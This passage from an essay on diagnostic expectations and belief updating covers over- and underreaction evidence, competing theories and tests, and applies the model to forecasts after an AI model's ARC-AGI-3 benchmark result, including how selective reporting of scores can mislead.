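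Augenblick and colleagues looked for the same pattern outside the laboratory, so they needed a test that works when nobody knows how strong the evidence is. They used the fact that rational beliefs shouldn't move unless the person is learning something. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability. Uncertainty is the probability times one minus the probability, so it is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty.

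In the poker chip example, someone who is correctly 80% sure of the mostly red bag has a 68% chance of drawing another red chip, which should raise her confidence to 94%, and a 32% chance of drawing a blue one, which should lower it to 50%. Her average movement and the average fall in her uncertainty are both 0.042. If she counted the new chip twice, her confidence would go to 98% or 20%. Her average movement would rise to 0.138, but her uncertainty would fall by only 0.098 on average. Movement greater than the fall in uncertainty is a sign of overreaction, and less movement than that is a sign of underreaction.

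The researchers applied this test to more than 5 million bets on Betfair, a betting exchange, covering over 20,000 sports events. They also used the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of US shares, to work out the probabilities traders gave to different future values of the index. They had no direct measure of the strength of evidence in either market, so they used the time left as a proxy. A goal in the first few minutes is usually weaker evidence of who will win than one near the end.

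In all five sports, prices moved too much early in the game and too little for most of the later part. In the options market, they moved too much until roughly ten trading days before expiry, and after that they moved by the right amount or too little. If beliefs are rational, a regression of movement on the fall in uncertainty should have a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.81 and 0.95 for the sports and about 0.7 for the options. The hockey result is fragile, because its slope was no longer reliably different from 1 when the researchers divided the games into fewer periods.

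These market data show that the pattern also occurs outside experiments in which people guess about cards for small rewards. They are much less useful for deciding between the explanations, because the time left before an outcome is also how far ahead people are forecasting. Misjudged persistence and limited memory both predict overreaction to distant outcomes. The later underreaction is more distinctive, since neither theory predicts it in its simple form. However, prices aren't one person's beliefs, and a market can respond slowly because of how people trade.

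Defenders have a better reply to the evidence on weak signals than to the evidence on strong ones. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) developed a "smooth" version of diagnostic expectations which predicts more overreaction when signals are weak and when forecasts look further ahead. The distorted density for normal curves shows how this can happen. The basic formula assumes that beliefs with and without the news have the same spread. Suppose people compare today's beliefs with the less certain ones they held before the news. Let R be the variance of their beliefs after the news divided by the variance before it. The same algebra as before then replaces θ with a smaller number:

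effective θ = θ × R ÷ (1 + θ × (1 − R))

Weak news barely reduces uncertainty, so R is close to 1. If θ is 0.91 and the news removes 5% of the variance, the effective θ is 0.83. If the news removes 80%, the effective θ is only 0.11. Today's news usually removes little of the uncertainty about the distant future, so overreaction is also stronger in long-range forecasts. Because the effective θ never falls below zero, this version can explain why people overreact less to strong evidence but not why they underreact to it.

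The theory of misjudged strength also leaves some errors unexplained. In the 1978 experiment, physicians greatly overestimated the chance of disease after a positive test, giving an average answer of 56%. The test result was strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, so the formula of Augenblick and colleagues implies that physicians would underreact and answer less than 1%. The card experiment always started from even odds, so ignoring prior probabilities would have caused no additional error in it. Judgments about rare events need some further explanation, which could be representativeness or simple neglect of how rare the event is.

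### Complex problems and extreme outcomes

A choice between two decks is unusually simple. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) argue in *Over- and Underreaction to Information* that people first simplify a complicated problem by attending to the possibilities that stand out, then process the simplified problem imprecisely, much as in the theory of Augenblick and colleagues. Their model predicts overreaction in complex settings and when signals are noisy. Augenblick and colleagues report that an experiment in an earlier version of the paper also found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones.

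An effect of complexity could reconcile laboratory studies of card decks with surveys of economists, who have to consider thousands of possible outcomes. To test for it, an experimenter could keep the likelihood ratio between two possibilities the same and add more possibilities to the problem. Under the diagnostic formula with a fixed θ, the believed odds between the original two wouldn't change, because they depend only on those two. If people overreact more as possibilities are added, complexity has an effect that the formula leaves out.

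Defenders of diagnostic expectations can accept this account. Something has to determine which possibilities stand out, and representativeness is a natural candidate. People might attend to the outcomes that the news has made more likely and then misjudge the strength of the evidence for them. Representativeness would then explain part of the overreaction, and θ would no longer be a fixed number.

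Some kinds of news also allow for more extreme outcomes than others. Augenblick and colleagues mention work by Spencer Kwon and Johnny Tang (2022), who try to explain both under- and overreaction in stock markets by how extreme the possible outcomes are. Extremeness isn't the same as strength of evidence, because news can be weak evidence of an enormous gain.

Diagnostic expectations itself implies that people will overreact more to news about extreme outcomes. Suppose one company will either grow by 10% or not grow at all, and good news raises its chance of growing from 10% to 50%. Another will either grow by 200% or not grow at all, and good news raises its chance of growing from 0.5% to 2.5%. In both cases, expected growth should rise from 1% to 5%. With a θ of 1 for both companies, the distorted probabilities are 90% for the first and 11.6% for the second, so the forecaster expects growth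 of 9% and 23%. He exaggerates the change in expected growth by a factor of two for the first company and more than five for the second. Stronger overreaction to news about extreme outcomes would therefore support the theory, but underreaction to news about ordinary outcomes would still count against it.

Underreaction may not be a mistake, though, if people doubt the news. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, show that someone who follows Bayes' rule but doubts the source can look biased, particularly when a message is rare. Suppose a reliable source would send a certain message 1% of the time if a claim is true and 0.1% of the time if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 10. You think there is a 10% chance that the source is unreliable and would send the message 1% of the time either way. Your ratio is then only 5.3. If a reliable source would instead send the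 message 50% of the time when the claim is true and 5% when it is false, with the other numbers unchanged, your ratio is 9.8. Both messages would have a ratio of 10 if you fully trusted the source, but the rare one gives you more reason to doubt it.

Uneven underreaction can also look like representativeness. In Kovach (2021), *Conservative Updating*, a person's new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the one given by Bayes' rule, and the weights can vary with the news. Someone who takes in vivid news fully and mostly ignores dull news will seem to give vivid news too much weight, but never overshoots the correct belief. A test for overreaction therefore has to compare people's response to news with the correct response, not just with their response to other kinds of news.

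### Where the predictions differ

The absence of news is a good test because overreaction to news should disappear when there is none. In the card experiment, 72 participants saw a card that was equally likely to come from either deck, and 69 of them answered exactly 50%. Because they had also started at 50%, they may have correctly ignored the card, or they may have responded to useless information by giving up and saying "fifty-fifty".

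*Fooling Yourself* shows that some people reset their beliefs after receiving uninformative evidence. In its story task, participants judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and some of the clues favoured neither. After such a clue, participants changed their stated probability 76% of the time, often to exactly 50%, even when the earlier evidence strongly favoured one suspect. The researchers classified 37% of participants in the story task as resetting in this way, compared with 22% in the urn task. The figure was 9% when an explicit message that there was no new information replaced the uninformative clue.

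Diagnostic expectations predicts some movement after an uninformative clue, because earlier overreaction should reverse. Someone who went to 93% after a red chip should return to the correct 80% when the next draw is uninformative. Neither this theory nor the others predict a jump to 50%. Any test that uses a period without news therefore has to check whether people return to the rational forecast or move toward the middle of the scale.

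The table shows what the simplest version of each theory predicts for a quantity that is currently above its average. "Transitory news" means a shock that has no effect on the next period.

| | Diagnostic expectations | Misjudged persistence | Limited memory | Misjudged strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news | Correct forecast | Forecast too high | Forecast too high | Correct forecast |
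| Weak news | Overreaction | Overreaction | Overreaction | Overreaction |
| Strong news | Overreaction in the same proportion | Overreaction in the same proportion | Overreaction in the same proportion | Underreaction |
| Transitory news | No reaction, which is correct | Overreaction, if people think the effect will last | Overreaction, at its strongest | No reaction, which is correct |

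## The dispute over what news is compared with

The theory of diagnostic expectations predicts correct forecasts when there is no news, but only if people compare today's information with last period's. If they compare it with older information, last year's news can still distort this year's forecasts. Nobody can observe which comparison forecasters make, and the idea of representativeness doesn't determine which one they use.

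### How long overreaction lasts

Suppose an index has a persistence of 1, so every shock is permanent. It has been at 0 until a shock raises it to 1, where it stays. The rational forecast for every later period is 1. A diagnostic forecaster with a θ of 1 adds to this forecast the whole difference between it and the forecast he compares it with.

If he compares today with one period back, he forecasts 2 right after the shock and 1 a period later, when his comparison already includes the shock. If he compares today with four periods back, he forecasts 2 for four periods and then 1. He might also compare today with a slow-moving average of older information. In the last column of the table, the comparison closes a quarter of its remaining gap each period, so the information in it is four periods old on average.

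| Periods since the shock | One period back | Four periods back | Slow-moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.24 |

The choice of comparison determines how long overreaction lasts and whether it ends suddenly or fades. Even "one period back" is ambiguous, because the economist chooses how long a period is. Overreaction to a piece of news lasts three months in a quarterly model and a year in an annual one.

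Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2024), in *Diagnostic Business Cycles*, use the term "distant memory" for comparisons further back than one period. They note that a comparison four quarters back seems to fit the surveys of professional forecasters well, while 11 quarters fit best in the study of stock analysts. These lags came from fitting the data, and no theory predicted that stock analysts would look back almost three times as far as macroeconomic forecasters.

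The usual test for overreaction may not show how far back people look. If a new permanent shock arrives every quarter and θ is 1, each extra point in the latest forecast revision goes with a forecast error 0.4 points lower on average, whether people look back one quarter or four. Older revisions are more informative. The revisions from each of the previous three quarters predict today's error as strongly as the latest one if people look back four quarters, but not at all if they look back one.

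A very distant comparison also makes diagnostic expectations harder to distinguish from misjudged persistence. In the earlier example, the index fell to 1 as expected, and someone who overestimated its persistence forecast 0.95 for next year instead of 0.80. A diagnostic forecaster who looks back far enough for his comparison forecast to be about 0 also forecasts 0.95, with a θ of only 0.19. The two disagree only about later years. For five years ahead, the diagnostic forecaster predicts 0.39 and the other predicts 0.77. So an error without recent news is evidence against the one-period version of the model, but not against every version.

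### Plans that people don't expect to keep

Distant comparisons make it harder to model people who plan ahead, because they can violate the law of iterated expectations. Under this law, which economists usually assume, today's forecast of tomorrow's forecast is the same as today's forecast. If you expect to raise your income forecast tomorrow, you should already have raised it today.

In the example with a permanent shock, this works if the forecaster looks back one period. An observer can tell that his next forecast will be 1, but before the shock she would have predicted 0. Applying the diagnostic formula to his next forecast gives 1 + (1 − 0) = 2, which matches his current forecast for the index.

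With a four-period comparison, the observer can tell that his next forecast will still be 2. The formula now gives 2 + (2 − 0), or 4, so he expects to forecast 4 next period even though he expects the index to be at 2.

If the index is a family's income, the family plans next year's spending for an income of 2 but expects that next year it will spend as if its income were heading for 4, so it doesn't expect to follow its plan. *Diagnostic Business Cycles* calls such choices time-inconsistent. An economist then has to specify how much people know about their own future beliefs. In a later model, Bianchi and colleagues assume that people are naive about this, so workers choose their hours today as if they will make rational spending decisions next period.

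The model includes distant memory despite this complication because it helps the model fit the economy. The paper found that distant memory played a critical role in reproducing the boom and bust that follow a change in monetary policy. It can also turn one shock into repeated cycles, because people act on their beliefs. For example, optimistic businesses might build too many factories, then cut back too far once their comparison includes the boom and ordinary conditions look disappointing.

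### Letting the distortion depend on uncertainty

The basic formula gives the comparison beliefs the same spread as today's beliefs, although people knew less in the past. *The social value of overreaction to information* justifies this by assuming that traders compare the signals they received with signals that would have exactly confirmed their expectations. Traders would be equally certain after either set of signals, so the spread is the same.

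The "smooth" version of the model instead uses people's actual past beliefs, with all their uncertainty. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2026), in *Smooth Diagnostic Expectations*, present this as a small change that is closer to the original idea of representativeness. As the previous section showed, it reduces the effective θ when news removes much of the uncertainty. It also distorts the spread:

believed variance = true variance ÷ (1 + θ × (1 − R))

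As before, R is the variance after the news divided by the variance before it. If the news reduced uncertainty, R is below 1. Values near the middle of the distribution have become more likely, which makes them representative, so people give them too much weight and become overconfident.

The table applies this to the index with a persistence of 0.8 and a θ of 0.91.

| Comparison | Forecast for | Effective θ | Believed standard deviation as a share of the true one |
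|---|---|---|---|
| One year back | Next year | 0.41 | 86% |
| One year back | Five years ahead | 0.84 | 98% |
| Four years back | Next year | 0.24 | 81% |
| Four years back | Five years ahead | 0.76 | 96% |

The effective θ is again larger in long-range forecasts, but overconfidence is worst in short-range ones. This version would therefore have trouble explaining survey data in which the most overconfident forecasts also overreacted most. Comparing news with a more distant reference point makes the overreaction weaker and longer-lasting.

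Bianchi and colleagues compared their model with data on firms' forecasts of their own growth. The firms' average error was about 14 percentage points, but they expected an average error of only 2.3 points. The model produced an expected error of 1.7 points, although the researchers hadn't fitted it to the firms' expected errors. It did less well on overreaction, producing a coefficient of 0.095 compared with 0.173 in the data.

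The smooth version also implies that people overreact more when news makes the future more uncertain. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with individual forecasts of 15 economic series from the Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1968 and 2023. They repeated the regression of forecast errors on revisions but allowed the coefficient to differ in quarters of unusually high uncertainty. A more negative coefficient in those quarters would mean stronger overreaction.

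They first treated uncertainty as high in quarters when forecasters disagreed unusually widely. The coefficient was more negative in those quarters for 14 of the 15 series, and the difference was significant at the 5% level for seven. For unemployment, the coefficient was +0.25 in normal times, which indicates underreaction, and −0.63 in uncertain times. With θ fixed, the basic formula predicts no such difference.

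But wide disagreement may result from overreaction. If forecasters see different information and start to exaggerate it for any reason, their forecasts will spread out and the researchers will label the quarter uncertain. The researchers' second measure avoids most of this problem because it uses an uncertainty index based on many economic series. With this measure, the coefficient was more negative in uncertain times for all 15 series, and significantly so for six.

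This is good evidence that the strength of overreaction varies, but weaker evidence for the smooth formula. Most of the uncertainty fell in four episodes, including the 2007–2009 recession and the COVID-19 pandemic, when forecasters may have made unusual mistakes for other reasons. The formula also depends on how much uncertainty has risen since the comparison date, but the test used quarters in which uncertainty was high. Neither version of the model explains why forecasters underreacted to unemployment news in normal times.

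Afrouzi and colleagues found in the laboratory that people overreacted most to the least persistent processes, and the smooth version fits this result better than the basic one does. With a one-year comparison and a θ of 0.91, its effective θ for next year's forecast rises from 0.41 to 0.85 if persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But neither version can explain why participants also reacted to shocks with no persistence at all, unless the participants misunderstood the process.

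### Whether there is a general comparison

In *Why Diagnostic Expectations Cannot Replace REH* (2022), where REH stands for the rational expectations hypothesis, Frydman and Frydman object to any attempt to find one formula. They start from Kahneman and Tversky's statement that representativeness has no general definition. In the Linda experiment, Kahneman and Tversky told people that Linda had been a student activist, which encouraged them to compare her with women who had not. Nobody gives investors a description that steers them towards a particular comparison. An economist who says investors compare today's rational forecast with yesterday's has added an assumption that doesn't come from the psychology.

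Frydman and Frydman also point out that Tversky and Kahneman rejected the "truth plus error" model, in which people have accurate beliefs that some other process then distorts. The diagnostic formula looks very much like such a model. Its defenders reply that it only describes the result of uneven recall. That is reasonable as psychology, but it doesn't justify comparing news with any particular baseline.

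To show how much the choice of comparison matters, Frydman and Frydman replace past information with a mistaken model of how the economy works. Suppose true persistence is 0.8 and the index has just risen from 0 to 1, so the rational forecast is 0.80. If the forecaster compares this with the forecast from a model with a persistence of 0.5, which is 0.50, and the distortion strength is 0.5, he forecasts 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.50), or 0.95, and overreacts. If the model's persistence is 0.95 instead, he forecasts 0.80 + 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.95), or about 0.73, and underreacts, even though the distortion works in the same way.

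They conclude that overreaction is an "artifact" of the comparison the economists chose. They overstate how often their model switches between overreaction and underreaction, because they count any forecast above the rational one as an overreaction, even after bad news. But the example above doesn't depend on that definition. Representativeness alone doesn't imply overreaction to news, just as it doesn't guarantee that stereotypes get the direction of a difference right.

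The objection doesn't show that forecasters use the alternative comparison, because Frydman and Frydman don't test it against forecasts. They also acknowledge that expectations can differ from the rational ones in countless ways. If economists can choose a new comparison for every data set, the theory can fit almost anything. Using past information as the comparison is an extra assumption, but it leads to predictions that could fail.

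Defenders can also point to experiments, such as the one with coloured T-shirts, in which people's judgments changed when researchers changed the comparison. In *Memory and Representativeness*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2020) showed participants two groups of images with different mixes of colours and other features. They report results that fit a model in which people's judgments about one group depend on what the other contains.

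These experiments are evidence that comparisons matter, which Frydman and Frydman don't dispute. They object that economists can't control or observe the comparison outside the laboratory, and an experiment that supplies the comparison can't show which one a bond analyst uses when nobody supplies it.

### Deriving the comparison from memory

A better reply would be a theory that predicts what people compare news with. In *Memory and Probability*, Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2023) try to build one from two regularities in how people remember. The first is similarity, meaning that a question brings to mind experiences that resemble it. The second is interference, meaning that other memories compete with the ones a person is trying to retrieve.

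*Memory and Representativeness* applies interference to judgments about groups. Bordalo and colleagues propose that a cue is less likely to bring a trait to mind if the trait is also common in other groups. "Irish" is a good cue for red hair, which few other people have, but a poor cue for dark hair, because most of the dark-haired people one remembers aren't Irish.

A toy calculation, much simpler than their model, shows how this can replace an assumed comparison group. In it, a man remembers 100 Irish people, of whom 10 have red hair, 40 light and 50 dark, and 100 other people, of whom 1 has red hair, 14 light and 85 dark. Each Irish person comes to mind with a probability equal to the Irish share of everyone he remembers with that hair colour, which is 10 in 11 for red, 40 in 54 for light and 50 in 135 for dark. Among the Irish people who come to mind, 16% will have red hair, 52% light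 and 32% dark. He therefore overestimates red hair without deliberately comparing the Irish with anyone. If the other 100 people had the same mix of hair colours as the Irish, his estimate would be correct.

Applied to forecasts, this would mean that people compare news with whatever past experience it brings to mind, rather than with last quarter or 11 quarters ago. Two analysts could read the same report and overreact by different amounts because only one of them had lived through a banking crisis. Researchers could test this by measuring people's experience before the news arrives.

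The wording of a question should matter too. Bordalo and colleagues say their model explains why people overestimate unlikely events when something brings them to mind but neglect them otherwise. Someone asked directly about the chance of a bank failure may therefore give a higher number than their general forecast implies. In the diagnostic formula, by contrast, the wording makes no difference unless it changes the comparison.

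Bordalo and colleagues also say that the memory model accounts for both overreaction and underreaction, and they report strong support from their experiments. This helps explain findings that a positive θ can't. But the model gives up the simple prediction that people always exaggerate news, and researchers still have to specify what people remember and which experiences count as similar. They can control both in laboratory experiments with images, but would have to measure them for an investor with 30 years of experience. Without those measurements, researchers would be free to choose what counts as similar, just as they were free to choose the comparison before.

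### Measuring θ in models of the whole economy

Economists can also try to measure θ without asking anyone for a forecast. If people base their spending and pricing on diagnostic expectations, their overreaction should show up in output, inflation and interest rates. Guo studied whether economists could estimate θ from these data, or whether a rational model with different settings would produce the same patterns.

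In a small model fitted to US data from late 1982 to 1997, Guo estimated θ at 0.57, with a 90% range of 0.41 to 0.74. In a larger model, in which prices and wages adjust slowly, the estimate was 0.72. Guo then treated each estimated model as the truth and searched for the closest rational version. With 80 quarters of data and a false alarm rate of 5%, a test could tell the two apart about 95% of the time in the small model and 99% in the larger one. In the larger model, for example, the closest rational version could match either the initial fall in output after an unexpected interest rate rise or how long the fall lasted, but not both.

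So diagnostic expectations can produce patterns that rational expectations can't produce within the same model. The search only compared two models with each other, so it doesn't show that these patterns exist in actual economies.

Measuring the size of θ is harder than detecting it. Because θ affects only the initial impact of shocks in the small model, larger shocks can partly make up for weaker overreaction. When Guo held the size of productivity shocks fixed, 80 quarters of data would distinguish one alternative, with a θ of 0.38, from the original only about half the time. The estimate also depends on the rest of the model being right. When Guo set one feature of the larger model to a wrong value and refitted the others, the best θ ranged from 0.10 to 2.00, the limits of the search, depending on which feature was wrong.

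All of these estimates assume a comparison one quarter back. The 0.90 from stock analysts is similar in size but assumes a comparison 11 quarters back, so it describes a much longer overreaction. In the smooth version of the formula, a θ of 0.91 can have an effective strength of only 0.41. Values of θ are comparable only if the researchers used the same comparison and version of the formula.

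## What the model predicts after a striking AI demonstration

The theory of diagnostic expectations was built to explain bonds, shares and economic statistics. Applied to AI, it makes a falsifiable prediction. After a capability demonstration (a public result that shows an AI system doing something new), people will raise their forecasts of advanced AI by more than the result warrants, then lower them again without any bad news. A good demonstration to examine is the result that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, achieved on the ARC-AGI-3 test on 3 September 2026.

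### What was news in Astra's score

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it, and the score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, and it controls, among other things, what the model remembers between moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The previous best score was 30.16%, which an Anthropic model reached in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

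The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Opus 5's 30.16%, and even that slightly favors Astra. Astra scored 62.7% at its "max" reasoning setting and 54.8% at "high", but ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at "high".

The remaining 37 points came from the harness, and a well-informed forecaster would have expected much of that gain. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported that preserving reasoning and condensing histories raised an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The Standard score was also partly predictable, because scores were already rising fast: GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% and Opus 5 about 30%. For someone who expected the next leading model to score 45%, only about 18 points of the Standard score were news.

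The clearest surprise was how few actions Astra needed. Before launching the test, ARC Prize expected AI to explore more than people do, even when it solved a game. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This result is a good candidate for real news because it contradicted the test designers' own prediction.

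It is less clear how much the result shows beyond puzzle games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argued that the games make the same demands as real-world tasks, including planning and adapting to something new. If so, Astra's score is evidence of how well it would do many other kinds of work. But in September ARC Prize pointed out that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world. It did not claim that Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

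Astra's other results were uneven. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement, gives its score on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, as 41.4%, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the announcement's version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol scored 60.9. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, Astra scored 57.2%, below the 65.0% of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

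### The futures that a forecaster would overweight

Suppose a careful forecaster considers four ways office work could look at the end of 2028. The "before" and "after" figures in the table are invented. The last column applies the distorted density to them, with θ = 0.91.

| State of office work at the end of 2028 | Correct chance before Astra | Correct chance after | Representativeness | Believed chance after |
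|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does most of today's office work | 20% | 30% | 1.50 | 41% |
| AI could do most of it, but firms adopt it slowly | 30% | 30% | 1.00 | 28% |
| AI excels at some tasks and is unreliable at others | 30% | 27% | 0.90 | 23% |
| AI has improved little since 2026 | 20% | 13% | 0.65 | 8% |

After the news, slow adoption and AI doing most of the work are equally likely. A high score on puzzle games is no reason to think slow adoption less likely than before. But the diagnostic forecaster thinks it is much less likely than AI doing most of the work, because only the latter became more likely. He also underestimates how likely uneven ability is, even though Astra's results are a fairly good example of it.

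This neglect is mild. Slow adoption and uneven ability have a combined chance of 57%, and he puts it at 51%. If people talk after a demonstration as though these futures had become impossible, either their θ is much larger or something other than diagnostic expectations explains their error.

The proportional error is larger for rare futures that the news makes much more likely. If a demonstration correctly raises the chance of some extraordinary outcome from 1% to 2%, the yes-or-no formula gives a believed chance of almost 4%. Bordalo and colleagues describe a similar error among stock analysts, who saw too many companies as the next Google.

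### From 20% to 41%

The first row of the table can also be read as a yes-or-no question about whether AI will do most of today's office work by the end of 2028. The correct odds go from 1:4 (20%) before the news to 3:7 (30%) after it, so the news has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7. With a θ of 0.91, the log-odds formula puts the forecaster's estimate after the news at about 41%. He raises his estimate by 21 percentage points when the news justifies a rise of 10.

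The value of θ used here comes from credit spreads, and we have no particular reason to expect people forecasting AI to share it. Even for credit spreads, θ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8, which would put the AI forecast between 35% and 53%. The 41% therefore only illustrates the model, and a real forecast of 36% or 50% wouldn't refute the model.

The model's predictions about direction and timing are easier to test:

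- Forecasts will move in the direction that the news warrants.
- They will move too far, for example to 41% when 30% is correct.
- They will later move part of the way back without bad news, from 41% to 30% but not to 20%.
- A demonstration that contains no new information will not raise them.

The size of the first move is hard to test directly because nobody knows whether 30% is correct. A forecaster who thinks the likelihood ratio is 2.8 will also go from 20% to 41%, and he may be right. But if no more news arrives, he will stay at 41%, whereas the diagnostic forecaster will go back to 30%.

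Questions with deadlines complicate this test, because the correct probability falls as time passes without the event. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening between September 2026 and the end of 2028, and that its chance of happening in any given month, if it hasn't happened yet, is constant. After three months without the event, the correct probability is about 27%. A researcher has to subtract this decline from any drop in forecasts before calling the rest a reversal.

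The researcher also has to decide in advance what forecasters compare the news with. The formula gives 41% if they compare it with what was known just before Astra's result, and 49% if they compare it with what was known when the correct chance was 15%. In the second case, the excess can also last longer.

The last prediction covers the case where OpenAI releases another video of Astra solving a game after ARC Prize has published the full results. People who know the results should learn nothing from the video. In the model of Bordalo and colleagues, only informative news distorts beliefs, so the video shouldn't raise their forecasts. A forecaster whose last estimate was 41% should give a lower one after watching it, because the excitement about the original result has passed.

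The theory of misjudged evidence makes a different prediction about the original result. A likelihood ratio of 1.7 is close to the point where people stop overreacting to weak evidence and start underreacting to strong evidence, so the formula that Augenblick and colleagues fitted gives 30%, almost exactly the correct answer.

### Other reasons to move too far

People can also overreact to a demonstration because it is vivid, as the theory of availability predicts. In that case, a vivid demonstration of an old ability should raise forecasts more than a dull report of a new one, whereas the diagnostic expectations model predicts the reverse. A researcher could randomly assign people to see the same result as either a video or a table. If both groups understood the result equally well but the video group raised its forecasts more, the model could not explain the difference.

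People may also forget that developers choose what to show. Suppose a breakthrough model has a 50% chance of producing a striking result on any given test, and an ordinary model has a 10% chance. If the developer commits to one test in advance, a striking result has a likelihood ratio of 5 and should raise a 20% chance of a breakthrough to 56%. But if the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best result, an ordinary model will produce a striking result 65% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.5, and the correct chance is 28%. Someone who ignores the nine unpublished tests will still estimate 56%.

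Astra's launch made this kind of mistake easy. OpenAI listed Astra's 99.9% in the same table as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5, with a footnote explaining that Astra had used a different harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that news coverage, including TNW's own, repeated the comparison with Sol without that caveat. OpenAI also notes that its demonstration clips are edited excerpts and that it reports each model's best score at any reasoning setting. With the Standard harness, Astra's scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the setting.

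TNW also reports that a Fortune investigation found OpenAI had changed five published figures after the launch. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that scores often change in the last hours before a launch while companies are still settling on a configuration. Either way, selection is a weaker objection to the ARC-AGI-3 result than to most others, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself and published the scores for both harnesses at every setting, and the Provider Adapter uses features available to any developer.

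Ignoring selection can produce what looks like a reversal. A person who reads about the 99.9% on launch day and learns about the 62.7% a week later should lower his forecast, but he is responding to new information, so this isn't the reversal that diagnostic expectations predicts. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know what each forecaster had read. It would also help to compare reactions to developers' announcements with reactions to independent tests whose results someone had committed in advance to publish. People who merely ignore selection should overreact only to the announcements, whereas diagnostic forecasters should overreact to both.

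A third possibility is herding, in which people change their forecasts because others have. It is often reasonable to learn from other people's forecasts, but not to count the same evidence again each time someone reacts to it. Suppose you read Astra's results and correctly go from 20% to 30%. You then see that a friend, who has read only the same results, has made the same change. If you treat that change as independent evidence of the same strength, you will go to 42%, almost the same as the diagnostic forecaster.

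If herding causes the overreaction, people who forecast privately before seeing anyone else's forecast should not overreact, whereas diagnostic forecasters still should. Forecasts collected after a week of online discussion can't distinguish the two explanations, or show whether a later decline comes from people revising independently or following one another.

### Testing whether forecasts move too much

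The earlier evidence from betting markets used a test developed in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019). The test compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty. The difference, called excess movement, averages zero for a rational forecaster.

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some AI milestone at 20%, then 50%, then 30%, then 60%:

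movement = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² = 0.22

fall in uncertainty = (0.2 × 0.8) − (0.6 × 0.4) = 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08

excess movement = 0.22 − (−0.08) = 0.30

She has changed her mind repeatedly and ended up less certain than she started, but this one path doesn't prove that her forecasts are irrational. Suppose that at 20% she was waiting for news that had a 40% chance of taking her to 50% and a 60% chance of taking her to zero. At 50% she was equally likely to go to 30% or 70%, and at 30% to zero or 60%. All these forecasts are rational, and she would follow the path above one time in ten. In the other nine cases her excess movement would average about −0.03, which brings the overall average to zero.

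A single path is strong evidence against rationality only if it contains a very large amount of movement. Augenblick and Rabin prove a limit which implies that a rational forecaster who starts at 20% should show movement above about 2.2 at most 5% of the time. That much movement would take roughly 25 jumps of 30 percentage points. They therefore recommend pooling many paths, with a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb. About 14 paths like the one above would be enough if they were reasonably independent. Fourteen people's reactions to Astra's score would not meet that condition.

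The test would detect diagnostic expectations if researchers asked for forecasts often enough. Suppose news is equally likely to move the correct probability from 20% to 30% or to 10%. A rational forecaster's average movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in the forecast, is 0.01, which equals the average fall in uncertainty. With a θ of 0.91, a diagnostic forecaster either rises to 41% and then falls to 30%, or falls to 5% and then rises to 10%. His average movement is 0.041, about four times the rational forecaster's. Researchers who asked only before the news and after the reversal would see two sensible forecasts and miss the overreaction.

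Excess movement alone doesn't identify the cause. Augenblick and Rabin show that it can also come from giving too little weight to earlier beliefs, as when people ignore how rare a disease is. In one of their datasets, more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and their forecasts moved about 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. Random errors in the answers would have to be implausibly large to explain this. The result shows that people's forecasts of world events can move too much, but it doesn't show that representativeness was the reason.

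When people correct an overreaction in the next period, Augenblick and Rabin think it is probably more effective to test whether each revision predicts a revision in the opposite direction. That test fits the basic version of diagnostic expectations well. But unlike the excess-movement test, it requires the researcher to choose how long a period is, the same choice that caused trouble in the dispute over comparisons.

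The excess-movement test also has two limitations that matter for AI. It can't detect any error in a change that starts from exactly 50%, because movement then always equals the fall in uncertainty. It also can't detect that someone missed the news. A forecaster who never hears about Astra but correctly uses everything else he knows will pass, so the test is poorly suited to assessing the complaint that people ignored evidence they should have noticed.

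### Why arrival dates are hard to test

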